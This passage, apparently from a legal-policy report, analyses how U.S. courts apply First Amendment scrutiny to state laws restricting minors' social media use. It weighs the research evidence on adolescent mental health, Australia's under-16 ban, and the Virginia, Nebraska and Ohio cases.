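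California had modeled its definition on obscenity law, hoping for the lenient review that New York received in *Ginsberg*. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, answered that obscenity covers only sexual material and that the country has no tradition of keeping violent stories from children. He cited the Grimms' version of *Cinderella*, in which doves peck out the stepsisters' eyes. California therefore had to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech was actually necessary to solve it.

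The state conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. It relied mainly on studies by the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few colleagues. Scalia objected that nearly all of this research showed only correlation, and he pointed to admitted flaws in the methods of most of the studies. He also thought the effects were tiny. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". In other studies, children felt more aggressive or made louder noises for a few minutes after playing.

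Anderson's testimony in a similar lawsuit weakened the state's case most. He had said that the effect sizes for violent games were "about the same" as those for violence on television. He had also admitted that researchers found the same effects when children watched Bugs Bunny cartoons, played *Sonic the Hedgehog* or looked at a picture of a gun. Scalia gave no figure for these effects and did not say how large an effect would have been enough. He remarked that proof of causation "would at least be a beginning", which suggests that such proof alone might not have saved the law.

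The law was also underinclusive, because California restricted games but not the books, films and cartoons that apparently had similar effects. It let any parent, aunt or uncle give a child the game, without checking that the adult was a relative. Scalia wrote, "That is not how one addresses a serious social problem." The law was overinclusive as a way to help parents, because it also restricted children whose parents did not mind the games.

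Parents also already had help from the industry, which rates its games. Its trade association encourages shops not to sell games rated M, for players 17 and older, to younger customers without a parent's consent. According to a 2009 federal report, about 20% of those under 17 could still buy them. Scalia replied that shops sell alcohol to minors at a similar rate, and that a state has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of progress toward its goal.

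### The separate opinions

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, voted against the law only because he found its definition too vague. He thought games might affect children differently from books, and he worried that the majority was demanding evidence that "may not be realistically obtainable given the nature of the phenomenon". This objection is serious because nobody can assign children at random to ten years of violent games, so a state may never be able to prove a harm that develops slowly. The majority answered that California "bears the risk of uncertainty".

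Justice Clarence Thomas dissented on historical grounds that did not depend on the studies. In his view, people at the time of the founding expected parents to control what their children heard, so the First Amendment does not protect speakers who bypass parents to reach minors.

Justice Stephen Breyer also dissented, but he applied strict scrutiny and concluded that California had met that standard. He cited studies that followed children over time, laboratory experiments with random assignment, surveys, brain imaging and meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. He also quoted six medical and psychological associations, which said in 2000 that more than 1,000 studies pointed to a causal connection between media violence and aggression in some children. Breyer listed the research on both sides in appendixes. He said he lacked the expertise to decide who was right, and he would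 have deferred to the legislature.

Scalia thought that a judge who could not tell which studies were right could not rule for the state. Breyer had the stronger argument on one point, because experiments with random assignment do provide evidence of causation and Scalia gave them little credit. But the majority's other objections would remain even if every experiment were sound, because a brief effect that also appears after watching a Road Runner cartoon is a weak reason to restrict only video games.

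### Deference to predictions in *Turner*

California had argued that it needed no proof of a causal link, because a legislature may predict one from competing studies. It relied on litigation over a 1992 federal law that required cable systems to reserve channels for local broadcast stations. Congress feared that cable companies would otherwise drop many of these stations, which would then decline or close. The Supreme Court considered the law content-neutral, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it five to four in 1997.

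The U.S. Supreme Court said there that judges owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions. They need only check that Congress drew "reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence". Congress did not have to prove that the stations would fail, and it could choose between conflicting economic forecasts.

In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC*, the government still needed a thorough record. Congress had held hearings for three years, and the parties spent another 18 months gathering evidence after the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back. The record ran to tens of thousands of pages and showed, for example, that the ten largest cable companies had raised their share of subscribers from just under 42% in 1985 to nearly 54% in 1989. Four justices were still not satisfied. In her dissent, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted some deference but insisted that judges keep "an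 independent duty" to examine the government's case.

Scalia refused to apply *Turner* in the video game case because California's law was content-based. A state can still rely on *Turner* if its social media law is content-neutral. Florida may therefore defend its ban on accounts for young children, which received intermediate scrutiny, with a reasonable prediction of harm. Virginia has to prove more because its one-hour limit is subject to strict scrutiny. But the Court deferred to Congress in *Turner* partly because Congress can gather large amounts of data better than judges can, so a state legislature that passes a bill after one afternoon of testimony has a weaker claim to deference.

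### Research on social media and adolescents

In May 2023, U.S. Surgeon General Vivek Murthy issued an advisory on social media and youth mental health. He cited research finding that adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media had about twice the risk of poor mental health, and he concluded that nobody could yet say the platforms were safe enough for children. Late that year, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

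Both conclusions can be right because Murthy asked whether anyone had shown the product to be safe, while the committee asked whether anyone had shown it to be harmful. Murthy's question is a sensible one about a toy or a drug, but strict scrutiny requires the state to show harm.

In correlational studies, the largest data sets show weak average links between digital technology use and adolescents' well-being. *Connected but at Risk*, a review of psychiatric outcomes, cites analyses of several large surveys in which technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. It also cites a study that measured screen time with device logs instead of participants' estimates and found no consistent link between screen time and dissatisfaction with body image.

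These averages may hide stronger effects of particular activities. *Time Out* (Sursely, Baran and colleagues, 2025) collected 217 studies of adolescents' social media use and mental health, 133 of which measured only the time spent. In such a study, an hour of messages from friends counts the same as an hour of videos about dieting. A state can therefore use this research more easily to defend a limit on hours than a ban on infinite scroll.

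In longitudinal studies, researchers follow the same adolescents for years, so they can at least check that heavy use came before the symptoms. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* followed 1,195 young people in Melbourne, who reported their use each year from age 12 to 18. Compared with participants who spent less than one hour a day on social media, about 6 more in every 100 of those who spent more than two hours had high depressive symptoms a year later. The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13.

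*Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents*, a study of 2,350 London adolescents, compared children who used social networks for more than three hours a day at age 11 or 12 with those who used them for half an hour or less. By ages 13 to 15, the heavy users had 1.47 times the odds of more severe depressive symptoms. If 20 in 100 light users reached a given level of severity, about 27 in 100 heavy users would. The researchers adjusted for other differences between the children, but only for those they had measured. An unhappy home can both lead a child to spend more time online and later make her depressed.

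**Experiments.** Random assignment deals with that problem. In 2018 the psychologist Melissa Hunt and colleagues had 143 students at the University of Pennsylvania either use Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat as usual or limit each to ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the students with the limit reported less loneliness and depression. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen adults to give up Facebook for four weeks in 2018 and found a small improvement in well-being. These results are evidence that the products cause harm, but only in adults over a few weeks. The participants also knew they were cutting back, which may have influenced their answers.

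Reviews of this research disagree partly because they combine different types of use. Lien and Feng (2026), in *Social Media Use and Mental Health in Adolescents and Young Adults*, pooled 59 studies with 547,697 participants and criticized many earlier meta-analyses for not separating types of use. *Everyday Digital Technology Use and Youth Health*, which covers 69 longitudinal studies of social media, separates intensive use, meaning long or frequent use, from problematic use, which resembles an addiction. It reports a strong association between social media and depression or anxiety overall, but not a consistent one for intensive use. It also describes the relationship as bidirectional, so distress may lead to more use as well as result from it.

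If the harm comes mainly with compulsive use, a legal limit on hours would restrict many teenagers who have no problem. The link between compulsive use and harm may partly result from how such use is measured, because the questionnaires often ask whether people feel distressed when they can't go online.

### What a correlation of 0.1 means for a million teenagers

Suppose researchers survey a million teenagers and find a correlation of 0.1 between hours on social media and depressive symptoms. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring 0.1 gives 0.01, so differences in hours account for 1% of the variation in symptoms, which sounds negligible.

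We can divide the teenagers into 500,000 heavier and 500,000 lighter users, and call the 200,000 with the most symptoms "distressed". If hours and symptoms both follow a bell curve, about 111,000 of the heavier users (22%) are distressed, compared with 89,000 of the lighter users (18%).

If the extra hours cause the whole difference, cutting the heavier users back to the lighter users' hours would mean about 22,000 fewer distressed teenagers. If distress leads teenagers to spend more time online, or family trouble causes both, cutting back might help nobody. The correlation of 0.1 is the same under each explanation. It is also a weak predictor of distress in any one teenager, since 78% of the heavier users are not distressed. The 0.4% of variation found in the large surveys corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, which would reduce the possible benefit to about 14,000 teenagers.

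An average can also hide severe harm to a minority. In this example, the heavier users' symptom scores average 0.16 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are). Every heavier user might be slightly worse off, or social media might raise the scores of 80,000 of them by a full standard deviation and not affect the other 420,000. An increase of that size would move a teenager with average symptoms above about 84% of her peers.

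A slight effect on everyone resembles the effects that Scalia dismissed. Preventing severe harm to 80,000 teenagers is a much stronger interest, but a limit on all heavier users would restrict more than five times as many people as it protects. The state would therefore need evidence about who is at risk, such as the Melbourne finding on 12- and 13-year-olds.

### The dispute over causation

The best-known advocate of a causal explanation is the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), he argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. He points to the timing of that rise in several countries, to the worse health of heavy users and to experiments on reducing use. He recommends that parents withhold smartphones until age 14 and that schools ban phones during the day, according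 to Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*

Psychologists such as Candice Odgers answer that Haidt treats correlation as cause, and that young people who are already struggling may use social media differently. In *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other*, Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) describe the existing evidence as inconclusive and of mixed quality.

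Researchers sometimes disagree about a single result. For *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 365 Australians aged 10 to 15 just before their country banned social media accounts for children under 16. Those who had started using social media younger reported more anxiety and depression. Age at first use accounted for about 5% of the variation in anxiety and 3% in depression. Bilston and colleagues think this supports delaying access, but they measured everything at one time, so they can't rule out that anxious children start earlier. José César Perales, a psychologist at the University of Granada, called the study "methodologically very simple" in Science Media Centre Spain's *Most young Australians intended to continue using social media*.

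The two camps disagree most about effects on whole peer groups. Haidt argues that a teenager who quits social media on her own loses touch with her friends, so experiments on individuals understate the benefit of everyone quitting. This is plausible, but supporters can use it to explain away any weak experimental result. Testing it requires reducing use across an entire age group, which Australia has tried to do.

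### Early results from Australia's ban

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Platforms that fail to comply risk fines of up to 50 million Australian dollars. Children and parents face no penalty.

For *Early days, early insights* (2026), Australia's eSafety Commissioner surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the ban took effect and again about three months later. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, since children can watch some platforms without an account or borrow someone else's. Sleep quality, self-esteem, well-being and psychological distress did not change.

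Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) found similar evasion in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, which followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. More than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms after three months, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026). Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 but not among those aged 12 and 13, and that 15% to 19% of the adolescents said they used a fake account. In a later survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, conducted in July 2026, 105 had kept or opened an account since the ban began, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026).

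These results provide almost no evidence on whether social media harms children, because too few children stopped using it. Suppose the drop of 4.4 percentage points was made up of children who quit, and each improved by half a standard deviation, a large benefit. The average for all children would improve by only about 0.02 standard deviations, too little for a survey of 803 to detect.

The results are more informative about the remedy. Half of the children who kept accounts told the eSafety Commissioner that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The regulator therefore blames the platforms' weak age checks and considers it too early to judge the policy. It also found a side effect, a rise from 23.3% to 33.3% in the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media. An American state that defends a ban as a way to help parents would have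 to explain why its ban would have a different result.

Some of the changes support Haidt's argument about peer groups. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer thought those without it were missing out. If enforcement improves, use may fall far enough to test the effect on health. The regulator plans to survey families until late 2027, and a separate four-wave study has begun (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026, *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes*).

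### Which legal standard the evidence could meet

| Evidence | Rational-basis review | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational surveys | Enough | Weak without other evidence | Not enough |
| Longitudinal studies of heavy use | Enough | Probably enough to show a real harm | Doubtful |
| Short experiments on reducing use | Enough | Helpful, but mostly about adults | Doubtful |
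| Records of a specific injury, such as grooming | Enough | Enough | Probably enough for a limit aimed at that injury |

Under intermediate scrutiny, a legislature could reasonably infer from the Melbourne and London studies that heavy use endangers some young adolescents, even though other researchers read the evidence differently. Florida's minimum age of 14 fits the Melbourne results fairly well. But in *Turner* the U.S. Supreme Court also found that the cable law served its aims "in a direct and effective way", and Australia's experience gives challengers a reason to doubt that an account ban would do so. Florida could reply that a ban works only if platforms check ages properly, and that platforms in Australia mostly had not.

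Under strict scrutiny, the same longitudinal studies face the objections raised against California's evidence in *Brown*. They don't rule out other causes, they describe some of the effects as small, and few of them compare social media with television or games, which the state does not restrict. A judge who followed Breyer would accept them anyway. The Virginia judge was also willing to find a compelling interest on the evidence before her, so not all trial courts apply *Brown* as strictly as Scalia wrote it.

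A state has a better chance when the cause of an injury is easier to trace. The editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) cites an Australian government study in which about 14% of social media users aged 10 to 15 had experienced grooming behavior. When an adult approaches a child through an app's messages, the state can show how the contact occurred without relying on a correlation. Such evidence supports a limit on messages from strangers, like California's private mode for minors, but not a limit on hours of use.

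The most useful study of a feature such as autoplay would turn it off for a random half of a platform's 13-year-olds and compare their sleep with that of the other half. Outside researchers can't do this without the company's help. Platforms routinely test design changes on random groups of users, so some of the best evidence may already be in company files. Juries in damages suits have seen a few of those files.

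## Choosing a restriction no broader than the harm requires

Under strict scrutiny, a state that has proved a product harms children must also show that no measure restricting less speech would protect them about as well. The challenger usually proposes alternatives, such as filters or parental controls, and the state has to prove that they would fall short.

Three Supreme Court decisions about sexual material, from 1997 to 2004, explain how to make this comparison. Since *Paxton*, they no longer govern a simple age check for pornography, but they still matter for any law that must pass strict scrutiny. Judges have recently applied that test to social media laws in Virginia, Nebraska and Ohio, with differing results.

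### What the government had to show about filters and opt-outs

*Reno v. ACLU* (1997) concerned the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to send indecent material to a minor online or to display patently offensive material where a minor could see it. People who post in chat rooms can't tell whether a minor is reading, so many could have complied only by censoring what they wrote to adults. The Court noted that a parent could have gone to prison for emailing birth control information to their 17-year-old at college if people in the college town considered it indecent.

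The government lost because it did not explain why a narrower law would have been less effective. Congress could have required indecent material to be tagged to help parents' software recognize it, exempted messages with artistic or educational value, or treated commercial websites differently from chat rooms. Congress also had not held hearings on the particular problems of the provisions it passed.

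*United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) concerned sexual cable channels that were scrambled for households that did not subscribe, though some sound and pictures still came through. Congress therefore required cable companies to block these channels completely or show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Most chose the night hours, so adults who wanted the channels lost them for two-thirds of the day. A milder rule in the same statute let any household have a channel fully blocked, free of charge, on request, and the government knew how that rule had worked in practice.

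While a court had suspended the stricter rule, fewer than one household in 200 asked for blocking. The government took this as proof that the opt-out did not work. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, reasoned that parents might not have heard of the option, or that the stray sound and pictures might have troubled few families. The government had no survey of how many children had actually seen or heard the programs. Kennedy wrote that "a court should not presume parents, given full information, will fail to act", so the government had to show that even a well-publicized opt-out would fail.

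Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, objected to Kennedy's reliance on informed parents. He argued that an opt-out does nothing for children whose parents are absent or inattentive, and he wanted the law to cover those families too. He cited an estimate that at least five million children were home alone each week.

The Court divided five to four again in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), this time over filtering software. The Child Online Protection Act threatened commercial publishers with fines and up to six months in prison if they posted material harmful to minors without checking visitors' ages. Kennedy reasoned that a filter works on the family's computer and leaves the material available to everyone else, so adults without children do not have to identify themselves. Filters might also protect children better, because about 40% of this material came from abroad and the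 statute did nothing about it.

The government objected that filters miss some material and that Congress can't force parents to install them. Kennedy replied that the government had not shown filters to be less effective than the statute, and that Congress could encourage families to use them. Breyer dissented on this point too, arguing that filters were already on sale, so relying on them meant doing nothing, which is always less restrictive than a law.

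Breyer's objection is strong when a judge only lists products that parents can already buy, but weaker if the government could do more with those products, such as paying for them or teaching parents to use them. It also applies to social media cases, where the usual alternative is the parental controls that platforms and phones already include.

### Restricting too much and too little

Judges also compare the speech a law restricts with the harm the state describes. A law is overinclusive if it restricts speech that doesn't cause the harm, and underinclusive if it leaves other sources of the same harm unrestricted.

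Dreamwidth, a blogging site, illustrates the first problem. Its co-owner told the court in the Ohio case that the site does not order posts by what each user is likely to find interesting. A state that blames personalized feeds for teenagers' distress will have trouble explaining why its law applies to Dreamwidth. If the same law exempted a video app with a highly personalized feed because its videos were mostly about sports, the law would also be underinclusive.

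A court may strike down a speech restriction for restricting too little, because a gap can show that the state has another motive or that the law can't achieve its stated aim. The Supreme Court tolerates some gaps, as it did when it upheld Florida's rule on judicial candidates in *Williams-Yulee*. Drafters who try to avoid restricting too much often end up restricting too little, since every exemption that spares harmless speech may also spare a harmful product.

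### Virginia's one-hour default

Virginia's SB 854 requires platforms to use "commercially reasonable methods" to determine which users are under 16 so that they can apply its one-hour limit. Each violation can cost a company up to $7,500. According to the law firm DLA Piper, Judge Patricia Giles accepted evidence that the apps can be addictive, that minors are especially susceptible to features that prolong use, and that heavy use is associated with anxiety, depression and self-harm.

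She still found the law too broad. A platform can't identify users under 16 without checking everyone, so adults would have to prove their age to read lawful speech. She also named three less restrictive alternatives: the parental controls platforms already offer, limits on smartphones in schools, and public campaigns to tell parents about existing safeguards.

School phone rules are the weakest of these, because they end when the school day does. The U.S. Surgeon General's 2023 advisory, which Ohio submitted in its own case, reports that nearly one in three adolescents use screens until midnight or later on a typical weekday. Parental controls are a much closer substitute for SB 854. A parent who wants a one-hour limit can often set one already, so the law mainly adds a limit in homes where the parent has done nothing.

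Giles objected to that feature. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Virginia Time Limits For Social Media* quotes her as writing that Virginia may not make minors' access to protected speech depend on their parents overriding "a government-imposed default limit". Her view follows *Playboy*, where the Court preferred a block that parents could request to one that applied to everybody. Virginia's best reply is that many parents don't know the controls exist, but under *Playboy* the state would have to show that telling parents about them would not be enough.

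### Nebraska's consent rule for anyone under 18

Nebraska's Parental Rights in Social Media Act requires a parent's consent before anyone under 18 can hold a social media account. Platforms must verify the age of each applicant and of any consenting parent, who must also sign a form or swear an oath. Judge John Gerrard blocked the act's main provisions in late June 2026.

*Another Parental-Consent Statute, Another Injunction* (Calvert, 2026) explains that the problem was a mismatch between Nebraska's evidence and the services its law covered. The state blamed personalized feeds that show teenagers content about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. But the law covers any site where account holders can communicate through posts, with several exemptions. A 17-year-old would need a parent's signature to join a gardening forum that lists posts in the order they arrive, even though it has no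 personalized feed.

Gerrard wrote that Nebraska seemed to blame social media platforms in general for endemic mental health problems, and that this was "not borne out by the evidence at this early stage". He might have been more receptive to a consent rule limited to the feeds Nebraska had described. The exemptions also leave a gap, because they cover sites devoted mainly to shopping or career development, even if those sites personalize what a teenager sees.

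Nebraska also argued that it was regulating contracts, not speech. Gerrard rejected this because the age check applies only to sites where users can communicate with one another.

Nebraska has appealed to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that also covers Arkansas and five other states. The state argues that the First Amendment does not protect speech with minors if their parents do not consent, according to MediaPost's *Nebraska Battles Tech Industry Over Social Media Restrictions* (2026). If the court agrees, Nebraska won't have to show that its law is narrow, because the law will not restrict protected speech. But the argument resembles Justice Thomas's dissent in *Brown*, which no other justice joined. It also makes no distinction between a parent who has refused consent and one who has never considered the question.

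### Ohio's law and its three opinions

Ohio's Parental Notification by Social Media Operators Act, passed in 2023, requires certain sites to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open an account, and to refuse access without it. It covers sites where users can interact socially, build profiles, list their contacts and post content, if the site targets children or children can reasonably be expected to visit. The law's exemptions include product reviews and comments on the pages of "established and widely recognized" news outlets.

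Federal trial judge Algenon Marbley struck down the law in April 2025. He thought it covered thousands of sites that nobody had shown to be harmful, including Dreamwidth and the book site Goodreads. In June 2026, two of the three Sixth Circuit judges in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* voted to reverse him, but for different reasons.

| | Judge Eric Clay | Judge Alice Batchelder | Judge Kevin Ritz |
|---|---|---|---|
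| Can NetChoice assert minors' speech rights? | No | No | Yes |
| Does strict scrutiny apply? | Yes | Doubtful, but not decided | Yes |
| Does the law pass strict scrutiny? | Yes | Not decided | No |
| Who should win? | Ohio | Ohio | NetChoice |

Only Clay concluded that the law was narrowly tailored. News reports attributed his statement that it "precisely targets" the problem to the court, but it expresses one judge's view.

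Clay accepted the protection of children as a compelling interest and thought Ohio had better evidence than California had in the video game case. He rejected NetChoice's main alternative, telling parents about existing tools. He reasoned that children have many ways to get online, often anonymously, and that parents can't look up the controls on a platform they have never heard of. A consent rule makes the platform contact the parent before the child joins.

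He considered parental consent only a "marginal burden" on speech. He thought the danger came from children's unsupervised use, so a parent's involvement would reduce it. He added that consent rules would not always be acceptable, for example if a state used them to censor information about American history or medical services.

His reasoning about parents is plausible, but he cited no study showing that giving consent once leads parents to supervise more closely. He did not discuss the warning in *Playboy* against presuming that informed parents will fail to act. He also faulted NetChoice for not identifying which of its members lacked harmful features, although under strict scrutiny the state normally has to justify the law's reach. Clay could reply that NetChoice had to show that many applications were unconstitutional because it challenged the whole law.

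Two details make the law less intrusive but also less likely to work. Ohio's lawyer told the trial court that platforms do not have to verify a user's age. Adults can therefore stay anonymous, but a 14-year-old who claims to be 16 avoids the consent rule. Clay also adopted Ohio's reading that a site can avoid penalties by no longer requiring users to accept a contract. That fits the state's concern about unfair terms, but a site without a contract could be just as hard for a child to stop using.

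Batchelder did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment. Because NetChoice had challenged the law as a whole, she thought it had to show every service the law covered and how the law affected each. For example, a platform may be expressing itself when it arranges a feed but not when it delivers a private message. NetChoice had told the trial court that the existing record was sufficient, and she held it to that position. She also questioned whether the law was content-based. Another panel could share all her doubts and still find the law too broad on a fuller record.

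In dissent, Ritz agreed with Clay that social media can harm minors and that protecting them is a compelling interest, but he found that the law restricted both too much and too little. Once a parent consents, the child may use the site for as many hours as she likes. He could not see how one-time consent would prevent lost sleep or compulsive use. He saw the same gap in the California game law, which also treated one adult's approval as enough.

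He found the law overinclusive because it covers sites without the harmful features. He quoted Marbley, who compared it to a library that responds to worries about its adult section by requiring a permission slip from every child at the door. He also doubted the verification methods. One of them is calling a toll-free number, and the person answering can't tell whether the caller is the parent.

Ritz's proposal on contracts was more specific than anything NetChoice offered. If the problem is that children agree to unfair terms, Ohio could ban those terms for minors without stopping anyone from opening an account. The terms Ohio cited let Facebook show a user's name and profile picture next to advertisements and disclaim liability.

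His weakest point is that requiring one-time parental consent achieves almost nothing unless parents refuse. A mother who learns that her 13-year-old wants an Instagram account may start asking about it, even if she consents. But the state had no evidence of how often this happens.

### Press reports, criticism and the petition

Several reports treated Clay's opinion as the majority's. ABA Journal's *Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored by court* said that the majority found no violation of children's First Amendment rights, although both judges who ruled for Ohio had refused to let NetChoice raise those rights. JURIST's *US federal appeals court restores Ohio social media restrictions for minors* quoted Clay's analysis as the majority's. The legal blog internetcases' *Ohio children's social media law upheld on appeal* noted that the panel was fractured but reported that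 the court had found the law narrowly tailored.

The mistake is understandable because Clay wrote the lead opinion and stated his conclusion on tailoring in its final section, but he also explained there that Batchelder would not reach the merits. MediaPost's *NetChoice To Ask SCOTUS To Block Ohio Parental Consent Law* described the two judges' positions correctly. One judge's view on tailoring does not bind later courts as a majority's would, so a state that copies Ohio's law can cite Clay's reasoning but can't say that a federal appeals court has approved such a law under strict scrutiny.

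Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar who writes for the think tank American Enterprise Institute, wants the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. In *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, Calvert (2026) argues that the judge accepted a "potentially significant connection" between social media and harm, whereas *Brown* required a direct causal link. He also thinks the judge too quickly dismissed educating parents as an alternative.

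The second criticism is stronger. Ohio and NetChoice had agreed to proceed without discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) or expert testimony, so the court had little evidence about what informed parents would do. Ohio's record on causation was better than Calvert suggests. The Surgeon General's advisory cites a study of Facebook's spread from one American college to another, which found that Facebook's arrival was associated with a 9% increase in depression and a 12% increase in anxiety over earlier levels. Because colleges gained access at different times, researchers could compare students with and without Facebook, which is more informative than comparing heavy and light users. But the participants were college students, and Ohio's law applies to children under 16.

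In *Statement From AG Wilson on Ruling in Social Media Parental-Consent Case* (2026), Ohio's attorney general, Andy Wilson, welcomed the ruling for giving parents "the tools to be involved and provide oversight". But the ruling did not take effect immediately. MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law* (2026) reports that the Sixth Circuit refused to reconsider the case in early August.

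NetChoice then asked for time to petition the Supreme Court. Its *Motion to Stay Issuance of Mandate* (2026) stresses that the panel produced "no controlling opinion" and estimates that hundreds of thousands of minors in Ohio could lose access to these sites. It also relies on Justice Kavanaugh's comment that Mississippi's similar law was likely unconstitutional.

On August 17, the Sixth Circuit put its ruling in *NetChoice, LLC v. David Anthony Yost* (2026) on hold until the Supreme Court disposes of the case, provided that NetChoice files its petition within ninety days of the appeals court's final judgment. The petition was still "upcoming" on October 23, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026), though NetChoice had previewed its arguments in another filing that week.

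### The three laws compared

| | Virginia SB 854 | Nebraska Parental Rights in Social Media Act | Ohio HB 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age covered | Under 16 | Under 18 | Under 16 |
| Services covered | Social media, except services mainly for news, sports, entertainment, shopping, games or content chosen by the provider | Sites where account holders communicate through posts, except email, cloud storage, shopping, career sites and sites mainly without user content | Social sites that target children or can expect them, except product reviews, comments on established news outlets, search engines, cloud storage and internet access |
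| Restriction | One hour a day on each app unless a parent changes the limit | No account without a parent's consent | No account without a parent's consent |
| Age check | All users | All new account holders and consenting parents | None required; users state their own age |
| Alternatives considered | Parental controls, school phone limits, public education | A law limited to platforms that pose the risk the state described | Informing parents about existing tools (Clay rejected this); banning particular contract terms (Ritz) |
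| Result | Blocked for NetChoice's members in February 2026; on appeal | Main provisions blocked in June 2026; on appeal | Upheld in June 2026 without a majority on tailoring; ruling on hold since August |

The table suggests that a milder restriction is not always legally safer. Virginia would let a 15-year-old open an account without asking anyone, while Ohio would not, yet only Ohio has won on appeal. Ohio's advantage came partly from how NetChoice argued its case and partly from Clay's view of the evidence, so another state would be taking a risk if it assumed that Ohio had simply drafted a narrower law.

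### What a drafter can change, and what it costs

Each way of narrowing these laws leaves some children unprotected, but legislators can at least choose which children and record their reasons for a judge to read.

Lowering the age limit is the simplest way to narrow a restriction. Many platforms already require users to be at least 13, and a federal privacy law requires a parent's consent before certain sites collect personal information from younger children. A consent rule for everyone under 18 would therefore mainly add users aged 13 to 17, while a rule for those under 14, the cutoff for Florida's ban on accounts, would add only 13-year-olds. The lower limit fits the Melbourne findings on age, but it would not cover a 15-year-old who can't stop scrolling. A state could instead use age bands, requiring parental consent for the youngest users and only limiting messages from strangers for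 older teenagers.

Applying a restriction to a narrower range of ages does little to reduce the burden on adults, because a platform that must verify ages still has to check everyone. Ohio avoided that burden by letting users state their own age, but this made the law easy to evade.

Rules about particular features respond better to the objections in Nebraska and Ohio. Judge Brooks made a similar point about an Arkansas law in 2025, in a passage that NetChoice quotes, writing that the state had put barriers around whole platforms instead of "the content or functions that raise concern". If Nebraska required consent only for personalized feeds, a teenager without consent could still join the gardening forum and use Instagram with posts in chronological order. But the state would give up protection against harms that don't depend on the feed, such as bullying in comments. A company could also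 replace a listed feature with a new one that has the same effect, so the legislature would have to keep updating the list.

Drafters can choose among defaults that differ in who has to act. Suppose 100,000 families have a child under 16 on social media. If parents must request a time limit, and they do so as rarely as cable subscribers requested blocking before *Playboy*, at most 500 families will have one. If the limit applies automatically and a fifth of parents remove it, 80,000 families will have one. A state would prefer an automatic limit like Virginia's because it covers at least 79,500 more families. The legal objection concerns those same families, because nobody knows whether the parents approve of the limit, don't care or have never heard of it.

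A state could reduce the burden by letting the teenager change the default herself. For example, the app might stop after an hour and ask whether she wants to continue. This would hardly restrict her speech, and it would help users who lose track of time. But it would do little for those who feel unable to stop, whom the state most wants to protect.

A state could also require platforms to ask parents to choose a time limit when the account opens, with no option preselected. The state would then be carrying out parents' decisions. But the platform would have to find the parent and verify the relationship, which raises the same difficulty as Ohio's toll-free number.

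A law could exempt sites based on how many young users they have or how many hours those users spend there, rather than by topic, as Virginia's does for sports. That would remove one reason for strict scrutiny, but avoiding topics may not be enough. DLA Piper reports that Giles also considered Virginia's law content-based because it favored material chosen by the provider over users' posts. A size threshold avoids both problems but exempts small sites, and a small chat service with few moderators may be more dangerous to a 12-year-old than Instagram.

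These changes can be combined. For example, a state could require consent only for personalized feeds, only for users under 16, and only on platforms where young users spend more than two hours a day. This law would be much easier to defend as narrow than Nebraska's, but it would miss a teenager who spends three hours a day on a platform where most of her peers spend one.

Legislators can also strengthen their case by testing a milder measure before they pass a stricter one. Virginia could pay for a campaign about parental controls, send instructions to every family through schools, and survey parents before and after. Neither the government in *Playboy* nor Ohio had such evidence. Testing would delay a stricter law, perhaps by a year or two, and children would remain exposed in the meantime. The results might also weaken the case for that law. If parents knew about the controls and could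 use them but left them off, a judge would probably conclude that many of them did not want a limit.

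## Health warnings and damages suits in place of restrictions

A state that can't justify banning an app or limiting the time people spend on it can still require the company to warn users and let people who were hurt sue for damages. Neither measure forbids teenagers to read or post anything. But both can raise First Amendment questions, because a warning law makes a company speak and a damages award may make it pay for something it published.

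### When the government may require a warning

The First Amendment protects the choice to stay silent as well as the choice to speak. A warning label is compelled speech, meaning speech the government orders a private party to make. The Congressional Research Service explains that a law requiring a particular message counts as content-based, so it normally has to pass strict scrutiny.

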